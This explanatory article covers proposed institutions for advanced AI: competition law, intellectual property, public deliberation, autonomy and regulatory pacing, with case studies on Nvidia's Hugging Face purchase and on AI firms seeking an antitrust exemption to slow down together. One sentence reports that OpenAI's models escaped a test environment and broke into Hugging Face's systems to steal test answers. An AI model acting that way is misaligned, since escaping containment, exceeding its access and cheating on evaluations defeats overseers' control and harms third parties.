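# Institutions proposed alongside advanced AI: competition policy, intellectual property, democratic input and protection of autonomy

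## Why institutions are proposed alongside powerful AI

Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) deals mostly with alignment, which means making an AI system behave as the people who build or use it intend. Many researchers who expect very capable AI argue that alignment, even if it succeeds, will leave many problems unsolved. They want governments, companies and the public to build or adapt institutions while the technology develops. These institutions include laws, the agencies and courts that apply them, and organised ways of consulting citizens. The proposals concern competition between AI companies, ownership of inventions and creative work, the public's say over AI, and people's ability to decide for themselves.

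### Why alignment might not be enough

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes many people who expect superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in practically every field) as seeing only two possible outcomes. Either alignment fails and humanity permanently loses control, or it succeeds and people use the aligned AI to solve their remaining problems. If they are right, working on institutions such as patent law takes time away from alignment, the only problem that matters.

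An aligned system does what a particular person or group wants, which can harm others. Forethought's paper gives the example of a dictator. Today even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. Drones and robots aligned with the ruler's commands would do neither, so successful alignment would leave the population worse off. Companies present a milder version of the problem. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), a system that serves a firm's shareholders well may be "deeply misaligned" with the other people the firm affects.

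Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that systems that are each aligned can still produce a bad result together once they compete and react to one another. Großmann also argues that alignment has no clear definition and no general solution. The case for institutions does not depend on this second claim, because if the case holds at all, it holds even when every model does exactly what its owner asks.

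Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces human work. These systems now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to listen to wage earners, but that reason weakens once AI does most of the work. Competition speeds up the change, since a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and the winners can spend their money on political influence that makes further replacement easier. This could happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

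These arguments concern a future economy and have little measurement behind them so far. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that concentrated power can be dangerous even when the technology behaves as its operators intend, but argues that concentration alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one must also explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. That demand is fair, and it makes the dispute easier to test against evidence, because those means are courts, regulators and elections, and we can examine how they have handled AI so far.

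### Control by a few firms: competition law

The first danger is that a handful of companies end up controlling a technology that everyone else depends on. Reformers usually propose competition law ("antitrust" in the United States) to counter this. It bars rivals from fixing prices or dividing up markets, and dominant firms from shutting out competitors by unfair means. It also includes merger control, which lets officials review company purchases and block them or set conditions.

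To see where control could build up, one needs to know the AI supply chain, the layers of business that lie between a computer chip and a person using a chatbot. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, describe it roughly as follows:

- **Infrastructure.** Nvidia supplied most of the specialised chips as of 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power through their cloud services, and other firms collect or own the data.
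- **Models.** Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral AI build foundation models, large models that they train on broad data and that they or others then adapt to many uses.
- **Applications and distribution.** Other businesses download a model or connect to it over the internet, build products on it and bring those products to users.

Some firms operate on several layers of the market. Google runs a cloud service, develops its own models and supplies one of the two leading smartphone operating systems. In a competitive market, each layer would have several rivals and no firm would operate on more than one. Digital markets also tend to "tip" until one or two firms hold nearly the whole market, because more users bring more data, which improves the product and draws still more users. Computing power is already concentrated in two countries. The United Nations' *Preliminary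 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts the American share of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

More competition would not necessarily make AI safer. Forethought's paper warns that rivalry can reward whoever takes the most shortcuts on safety, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that powerful capabilities are harder to monitor when they are widely available. Competition law can limit one firm's hold over a market, but it is much less useful against a race among several firms.

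### Failing ownership rules: patents and copyright

The second danger concerns who owns what AI systems use and produce. Two bodies of law matter here, patent and copyright. A patent protects an invention. The inventor has to apply for it, and an office examines whether the invention is new and not obvious. If granted, the patent generally lasts twenty years from the application, and its owner can stop everyone else from using the invention, including someone who came up with it independently. Copyright protects the particular form of a work, such as the text of a novel or the code of a program, but not its ideas. It arises without an application, usually lasts for decades after the author's death, and does not stop someone else from writing something similar without copying.

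Lawmakers wrote patent and copyright law with human inventors and authors in mind. The problems for patents come mainly from what AI produces. If the law refuses protection whenever AI helped, companies may keep their discoveries secret. But if it grants protection freely, the firm with the most computing power can block competitors from whole fields. Forethought's paper lists "expansive patents at unprecedented scale" among the ways an early leader could make its advantage permanent. Copyright disputes are largely about training, because developers train models on enormous quantities of other people's writing, pictures and music. Weak protection leaves authors unpaid, while very strong protection could mean that only the richest developers can afford licences, which would add to the risk of one firm gaining a permanent lead.

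### No public say: deliberation

Someone has to decide what an AI system should do when the interests of its users, its owner and everyone else conflict. At the moment, the company mostly decides. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that institutions must settle whose interests have authority when people want incompatible things, because better engineering cannot. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that developers design AI for human flourishing, but warns that under central control the project could turn into "top-down cultural engineering".

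The usual proposal is deliberation, a structured process in which members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and reach a judgement. An opinion poll, by contrast, records what people think without first giving them time or information. Organisers often choose participants by lot, so that the group resembles the population, and let them question experts before they vote on recommendations.

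Großmann remarks that a fair process for choosing principles is more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but that it shifts the difficulty to defining a fair process. That includes settling who picks the question and the experts, and whether anybody has to act on the answer. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also suggests that, however well people deliberate, governments and companies that no longer depend on their work may have less reason to listen to them.

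### Losing the ability to decide: autonomy

Autonomy is a person's ability to form their own reasons and act on them, with real options and without manipulation. AI might damage both parts of this ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that AI use may affect people's ability to make informed choices and to act on them.

In one sense, autonomy means freedom from manipulation. Forethought's paper estimates that perhaps ten billion dollars a year is already spent on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. AI lets propagandists and advertisers produce arguments tailored to each listener, true or false, at very little cost. There is some evidence that such conversations work. In one experiment that the paper reports, short dialogues with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect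 lasted for a couple of months. Because persuasion can change beliefs for the better, as it did here, a law cannot simply forbid it. The law has to target methods that bypass a person's judgement, and these are hard to distinguish from other kinds of persuasion.

In the other sense, autonomy means keeping real power over one's life. A person could be well informed, free of manipulation and richer than before, yet have no influence on anything that matters. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". They point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output and that about 60% has long gone to workers as pay, so ordinary people shape the economy through their spending and work, whether or not anyone intends it. If AI took over the work, households might live comfortably on dividends or state payments while the economy served other purposes.

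People propose a legal ban on manipulation, enforced by a regulator. No comparable single law protects people from losing real power. That protection would involve income, voting, public office and rules about which decisions a human must make, and a ban on manipulative software would not address most of this.

### Too early or too late

Even a well-designed institution can come too late. The *pacing problem* is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules and bodies that govern it. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University calls this problem probably the greatest challenge for effective governance. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains in the same report that an international standard on managing AI risk took four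 to five years to develop.

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task an AI system can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. That length has been doubling every few months. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If that pace held, a standard that took four years to write would miss eight years of progress at the earlier rate.

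Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Progress has also been much faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

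Faster lawmaking alone would not solve the problem, because regulators also face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge set out in 1980. Early in a technology's life, regulators can still change its course but know too little to do so well. By the time they know what the harms are, businesses and users have built so much around the technology that change is slow and expensive. The United Nations panel describes a similar "evidence dilemma", in which it may be too late to act by the time policymakers have the evidence they need.

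AI policy has examples of both halves of the dilemma. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), suggests that the European Union's AI Act may be premature and could commit institutions to a course that does not fit how AI develops. Competition officials, by contrast, told Stucke and Ezrachi that their agencies had missed or underrated the forces that made Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft so dominant. Stucke and Ezrachi conclude that keeping a market open is far easier than reopening it.

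Forethought's paper argues that some problems can't wait for aligned AI to help design the institutions, though it agrees that others can. A group that seizes power with moderately capable AI will control the more capable systems that follow. Treaties and new agencies take years to negotiate, and better advice may not shorten that much. Some bargains are also possible only while nobody knows who will win. Two rival powers might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future's resources to a 20% chance of everything, and so agree in advance to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to agree. These arguments favour starting early, but they don't settle whether to build institutions faster or slow the technology. OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published rival plans on that choice in 2026.

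### Three tests

Institutions as different as a merger review and a citizens' assembly are hard to compare directly, but one can apply the same three tests to each.

1. **Does it have binding power?** An authority that can block a purchase can make a company do what it would rather not do. A panel of citizens whose advice the company may ignore cannot.
2. **Does it reach the danger it is meant for?** Strong powers over the wrong thing are of little help. CFG's analysis notes, for example, that the concentration of power falls outside the AI Act, so even perfect enforcement of that law would leave the first danger largely where it was.
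3. **Did it act in time?** What counts is whether the outcome was still open when the decision came. A judgment against a monopoly may be right in law and still change very little if customers have had no other supplier for years.

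## Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face: merger control in AI markets

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so officials in Washington and Europe have time to stop it or attach conditions. A court ruling due on 16 December 2026, about a much smaller Nvidia purchase, will partly determine whether the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, may review the Hugging Face deal.

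### What each firm does

Hugging Face distributes open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and change the models. A company that wants software to sort its customers' emails can search the site, compare a few models, adapt one to its own data and run it on rented computers. According to Nvidia's announcement, the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies.

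Nvidia mainly sells graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Developers program these chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software. Switching to another maker's chips is expensive because a team must convert and retest the code it has written and tuned for CUDA. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the purchase as part of Nvidia's wider push from chip design into the software and tools developers use.

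Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, which Bologa (2026) puts at $150 million in *AI Antitrust*, an article for the think tank CEPA. Hugging Face's own business does not explain that price, and an industry analyst quoted in Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* wondered how Nvidia would build a business on other people's models and data. A harmless explanation is that everyone who runs an open model needs chips, so Nvidia earns more when open models spread, whoever made them. But Nvidia would earn even more if those models ran best, or by default, on its own chips, and regulators worry about that.

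The deal also changes who has a stake in the site. Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (2023) listed Hugging Face's large corporate investors as Qualcomm, Google, IBM, Intel, Amazon, AMD, Nvidia and Salesforce. Several of them design AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. Having rival companies as investors gave Hugging Face good reason to treat all chips alike, and much of that reason disappears when one chipmaker owns it. According to HotHardware's *It's Official*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia a year earlier and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI".

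### The neutrality pledge

In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would stay open, that developers could still choose their own models, cloud services and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use the site. Ten civil society organisations still asked European competition authorities to investigate. In their letter, which Bologa quotes, they warned that Europe might go from depending on a few firms' models to depending on one firm's chips.

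The pledge has no time limit, and Nvidia named no outside body to check or enforce it. It also covers only some of the ways an owner could favour its own products. Nvidia could keep every rival chip on the site and still rank models higher if they ran well on Nvidia's chips, make its hardware the default when a user launches a model, or fix problems with CUDA sooner than problems with AMD's software. Hugging Face may also hold useful commercial information, such as which customers are trying other chips. No evidence has emerged that Nvidia plans any of this.

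Merger control can make such a promise legally binding. When Microsoft bought the games company Activision Blizzard in 2023, the European Commission approved the purchase on condition that Microsoft license Activision's games to competing streaming services for ten years. A condition for Hugging Face could name an independent monitor and require equal treatment in search results and default settings. Equal treatment in a ranking is harder to check than a licence, though, because a model may rank higher simply by being more popular.

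### The American inquiry

The US Justice Department is asking market participants whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Reuters cited two unnamed people, and the department declined to comment.

Firms planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days. To investigate further, officials can issue a "second request" for documents and data, which often extends the wait by months. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported that no such request had become public by 29 October. To block the merger, the Justice Department must show in federal court that the deal may substantially lessen competition.

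Regulators have used that power against Nvidia before. In 2020 the company agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British firm that licenses chip designs to much of the industry, including Nvidia's competitors. The Federal Trade Commission, the other US competition agency, sued in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. Officials feared then, too, that one customer of a neutral supplier would take control of it. The comparison is limited because a chipmaker that has designed its products around Arm cannot easily replace it, while a developer can easily upload the same model to both Hugging Face and a competing site.

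The department is also examining Nvidia's wider conduct, in an investigation that began under President Biden. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials want to know whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and other processors. Nvidia also paid $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its top executives, but did not buy the company. Officials are also examining whether Nvidia chose that arrangement to avoid a merger review. If it did, and the arrangement was lawful, merger control has a large gap, because a firm could get most of what it wants from a competitor without filing for approval.

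### Why European review is uncertain

The European Commission automatically reviews only mergers between firms with large enough sales. Under the main test, the firms together must sell more than €5 billion worldwide, and at least two of them must each sell more than €250 million within the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is below €250 million, so the deal fails this test. An alternative test lowers the EU threshold to €100 million but also requires minimum sales in at least three member countries. Hugging Face would have to earn most of its revenue in Europe to qualify.

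Sales are easy to measure, which helps firms know in advance whether they need approval. They are a poor guide to the importance of a young company that has millions of users and charges few of them. The Commission can still reach such a deal through Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, in four steps:

1. A national competition authority establishes that it may review the deal under its own law. In some countries it can use a "call-in" power, which lets it demand notification of a merger below the usual thresholds.
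2. The authority asks the Commission to take the case. It has 15 working days to do so.
3. The Commission accepts if the deal affects trade between member countries and threatens to harm competition significantly in the country that asked.
4. The Commission then reviews the deal as it would any other, and can approve it, attach conditions or prohibit it.

The dispute is about whether a call-in is a sufficient basis for the request. In September 2024 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that the Commission could not take cases from countries that had no power to review them. The case concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which makes cancer tests. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai led to the first referral the Commission accepted after that judgment, according to *Catch me if you can*, a commentary by the law firm Weil.

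Nvidia agreed to pay $700 million for Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software shares out computing work among GPUs. Run:ai's revenue was negligible, so the deal met neither the European nor the Italian thresholds for merger review, but Italy called it in and referred it to the European Commission. The Commission accepted the case on 31 October 2024 and approved the purchase without conditions on 20 December, finding no threat to competition, according to the Commission statement that IEU Monitoring (2024) republished.

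Nvidia sued anyway, presumably with later purchases in mind. It argues that Italy's call-in power is so loosely defined and discretionary that firms cannot predict whether a deal will be called in, that Article 22 does not allow referrals on such a basis, and that Italy made its request too late (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts (Boyce, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*, 2026).

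The case is before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. If it rejects both arguments, any country with a call-in power could try to refer the Hugging Face deal to Brussels. If it accepts the argument about call-ins, national authorities could still review the deal themselves but could not use that power to refer it. *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, described this result as a "huge headache", with several authorities reviewing one deal at different times. If Nvidia wins only on lateness, authorities could still refer deals they had called in but would have to act faster. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law, so the uncertainty could easily last beyond the planned completion of the purchase.

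If the court rules for the Commission, a national authority would still have to act before a review could start. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them, but Gray said that nearly all of the nine, apart from Italy, had used theirs only once. If the court rules for Nvidia, Germany or Austria could still make a referral without a call-in. They can review some mergers priced above €400 million and €200 million respectively, if the target does substantial business in the country.

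Even with the right to review the purchase, the Commission would have to explain what harm it does. A merger between two firms that make the same product ends competition between them, but Nvidia and Hugging Face sell different things. A General Court judgment of 9 September 2026 may help the Commission. The court upheld its decision to stop Booking, which dominates online hotel sales, from buying the flight agency eTraveli. In *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm*, Schrepel (2026) explains that the two firms hardly competed, but the court accepted that adding a few tenths of a per cent to Booking's market share could be enough to block the merger, because it would help keep competition in the market weak. Schrepel considers the ruling narrow, and Booking can still appeal.

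### Does AI tend towards monopoly?

The importance of merger control depends on whether AI markets would stay open without intervention. Vipra and Korinek argue that the most capable foundation models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Training a leading model has a large upfront cost, while serving each additional customer costs little. If *F* is the fixed cost, *n* the number of customers and *c* the cost of serving each one, the average cost per customer is *F/n + c*, which falls as *n* grows.

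Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and 100 million people want to use it. A single firm serving all of them must recover $100 from each to pay for training. If two firms split the users equally, each must still spend $10 billion on training, so each needs $200 per user. An entrant that attracts 10 million users needs $1,000 per user. The established firm can charge far less than the entrant and still make money, which discourages new firms from entering. Licence fees for training data would widen the gap.

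A growing market weakens this effect. With a billion users, a single firm needs $10 from each, while two firms splitting them need $20, and many customers would pay the difference for a product they liked better. But the effect returns if training costs grow as fast as the number of users. Vipra and Korinek add other obstacles for newcomers, including scarce computing power, talent and data. They expect strong competition among models behind the most advanced ones, and they accept that concentration could ease the competitive pressure to neglect safety. Rivals could also try to reduce this pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but that raises antitrust problems.

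They recommend stopping leading developers from extending their power into neighbouring markets and, if one or a few firms still dominate, regulating those firms somewhat like electricity or water companies. Three years before the Hugging Face deal, they also warned that large companies had reason to try to dominate the open-source ecosystem, including the platforms that host models.

Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale argue, in work summarised by Bologa, that market power in AI does a "double harm", because displaced workers earn lower wages while AI stays expensive. Suppose a firm pays 100 clerks $5 million a year, and an AI system that costs its supplier $1 million to provide can do the same work. If several suppliers compete, the price falls towards $1 million. The clerks lose their jobs, but the firm's costs drop by nearly $4 million, and competition should push it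 to pass much of that saving on to its customers. A single supplier can charge $4.9 million. The firm still replaces the clerks, who push wages down when they look for work elsewhere, but customers gain almost nothing. The example leaves out that a high price also slows adoption and so protects some jobs for a time, which makes the effect on wages harder to predict than the effect on prices.

Open-weight models limit how much a supplier can charge, because a customer who dislikes the price can run a free model instead. Competition in chips matters too, because if only Nvidia's hardware runs the free model well, Nvidia can collect the money that the model's developer gave up. The ten organisations' warning follows the same reasoning.

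### Prices and entry so far

The price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025. The index also found that the leading closed model's advantage over the leading open-weight model on a popular ranking by users shrank from 8% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

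These figures count against the "double harm" for ordinary uses of AI, where buyers have plenty of choice. They are weaker evidence against Vipra and Korinek, who predicted low prices and intense competition among models behind the most advanced ones, and GPT-3.5 was well behind by late 2024. The number of firms at the top is a better test of their argument. They described OpenAI as the clear leader in 2023, with Google and Anthropic following. All three still compete at the top, so no monopoly has formed, although their paper also allowed for a market with only a few producers.

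The count may overstate how independent the competitors are. Alphabet, Google's parent, has invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Nvidia has invested in both. Investors' money also lets developers sell below cost for years, so several firms can survive in a market that may later support only one or two. Nvidia's position is strong, but it faces competition from specialised processors that Broadcom and Google develop together, and from AMD, which has signed contracts worth billions of dollars with AI developers and cloud companies. These rivals give customers an alternative to Nvidia, but also give Nvidia a stronger motive to steer developers towards CUDA.

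### A faster tool: interim measures

In a merger review, officials have to predict what a company will do. If they let the deal through and the new owner then shuts out rivals, officials can bring a case for abuse of a dominant position, but such cases are slow. France's competition authority has been investigating Nvidia for years, and in July 2026 it said the inquiry was almost complete, according to *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

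Interim measures are temporary orders that protect competition while an investigation continues. To impose them, the European Commission must find that the conduct looks illegal at first sight and that waiting would cause serious and irreparable damage to competition. The Commission has rarely used this power, and its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years.

Italy's competition authority has put the tool to a new use, in a dispute over AI chatbots on the messaging service WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed its terms for businesses to exclude companies whose main product is an AI chatbot, such as OpenAI, but kept its own assistant on the service. Meta said that the chatbots were straining a system it had built for businesses to talk to their customers, and that people could reach the chatbots in many other ways. The authority ordered Meta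 to suspend the new terms in December 2025, about ten weeks after Meta published them and before they applied to chatbots already on WhatsApp.

The European Commission opened its own case that month for the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta it intended to impose interim measures as well. In March, before the Commission issued an order, Meta offered to admit competing chatbots in Europe for twelve months, for a fee. Neither Italy's order nor the Commission's warning settled whether Meta had broken the law. The fee showed a weakness in such orders, since a high enough fee keeps a competitor out about as well as a ban.

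Italy could act quickly because Meta had put the exclusion in writing. If Nvidia removed AMD's chips from Hugging Face, an authority could respond in the same way. Gradual changes to rankings and default settings would leave much less evidence, and developers might have settled on CUDA before an authority had gathered enough for an order. Merger conditions are better suited to that problem because they can require Nvidia, from the first day, to record and disclose how the site treats rival hardware.

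### Acting early or waiting

Many economists and lawyers think authorities should hold back. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, argued in 2024 that generative AI had already contradicted earlier predictions. Officials had believed Google, Meta and Amazon were almost unbeatable because they held so much data. OpenAI, a far smaller company without such data, then took the lead, so an authority that had acted on the old theory would have targeted the wrong firms.

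The judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook gave the classic form of the wider argument in 1984, which is that courts do more lasting harm by wrongly forbidding a useful practice than by wrongly permitting a monopoly. He reasoned that a monopoly's high profits attract competitors who eventually wear it down, while a forbidden practice may never be tried again. Applied to Hugging Face, the argument is that Nvidia could pay for better hosting, security and model testing, which an independent company with $150 million in revenue could hardly afford. The prospect of a sale to a large company also helps start-ups raise money.

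Those who favour intervention reply that internet platforms did not correct themselves in this way. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in 2020, when Google had led the market for well over a decade. In 2024 a judge found that Google had broken the law, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Supporters of early action think the remedy came too late to matter much, while sceptics can cite the same judgment as evidence that new technology brought competition to search when the court case had not.

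Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 is just as awkward for both camps. US officials let the $1 billion deal through and sued to undo it eight years later. In November 2025 a judge ruled for the company, now called Meta, because by then it faced strong competition from TikTok and YouTube. The ruling suggests that new rivals can appear, but nobody knows what Instagram would have become on its own, and users spent years in a market with one fewer competitor.

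Easterbrook's argument is much stronger against blocking the Hugging Face purchase than against attaching conditions to it. A ban would deprive the site of Nvidia's investment even if Nvidia's intentions were good. A duty of equal treatment with an outside monitor would be a small burden on Nvidia if it plans to keep its promise anyway. The duty could still slow changes to the site, because Nvidia might have to show that each new ranking or default did not favour its own chips.

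## The 2026 request to let AI companies slow down together

Competition law covers agreements between separate companies as well as mergers. In 2026, the heads of the leading AI developers said that the industry should slow down for safety reasons, but US antitrust law may forbid them from agreeing to do so. Subscribers sued them within a week, and the US government has shown little willingness to help.

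### What the companies said and agreed

In early June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. The institute wrote that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic expected to join a slowdown or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that countries and AI labs would all have to agree (Good Morning America, 2026).

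On 28 July employees of the main AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the means to arrange a pause, not a pause itself (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI and Anthropic then backed the statement as companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's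 dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators permanent access to its offices and systems.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

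He added that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, and that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

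On the public record, four companies agreed that slowing down was a good idea, but none of these replies contained a speed limit, a starting date or a penalty. The only firm commitment came from Anthropic, which promised on its own account to let in outside evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The main issue in the lawsuit is whether these statements also count as an agreement in law.

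### The exemption and the government's reply

Amodei wanted the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. Huamani (2026) reports both statements in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

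Some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Legislators often attach unrelated measures to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. In mid-November antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should grant an exemption at all. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

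The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", business slang for creating barriers that keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as one for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond the waiver for conversations that Amodei had mentioned. That waiver would let engineers compare notes on a dangerous capability, but a broad exemption could also let the market leaders decide together when to release better products.

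Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questions the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation and also for an antitrust exemption so they can agree on limits themselves. The two requests are compatible if the companies expect regulation to take years and want limits in place until then. Ferguson's suspicion is still reasonable, because a company that obtained the exemption would have less reason to keep pressing for regulation.

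### Why one company will not stop alone

The table shows the companies' difficulty using two developers, A and B, that can each slow down or race. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

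A does better by racing whether B slows (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that stops alone loses its customers and hardly reduces the danger, because its rival carries on. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

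If an enforceable contract penalizes any company that races by 2 points, racing yields 2 points against a rival that slows and −1 against one that races. Slowing now scores higher in both cases.

Fear of a disaster may also change the companies' payoffs without a penalty. Suppose that racing ahead of a slower rival is worth only 2, because the leader might cause a catastrophe that hurts everyone, including itself. Each company then prefers to do whatever the other does. They need proof of what the other is doing, but no punishment. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did so fits this version. The companies would rely mainly on outside evaluators for that proof, and would need a much more limited agreement.

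Nobody can observe which version is right. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the regulated companies. That test is not quite fair, since in either version a company may sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. The table also covers only A and B. Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, unless governments reach a wider deal.

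The table also omits subscribers. If "slow" is replaced with "charge a high price" and "race" with "charge a low price", the same numbers would fit a price-fixing cartel. Both companies would like prices to stay high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in the bottom right-hand corner, where they compete and customers benefit. The case for a joint slowdown is that AI companies racing each other may endanger people who are not their customers.

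### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains someone, so courts treat only unreasonable restraints as illegal. A violation also requires an agreement between separate parties, so a company that decides alone to delay a model for two years does not break Section 1, whatever its reasons.

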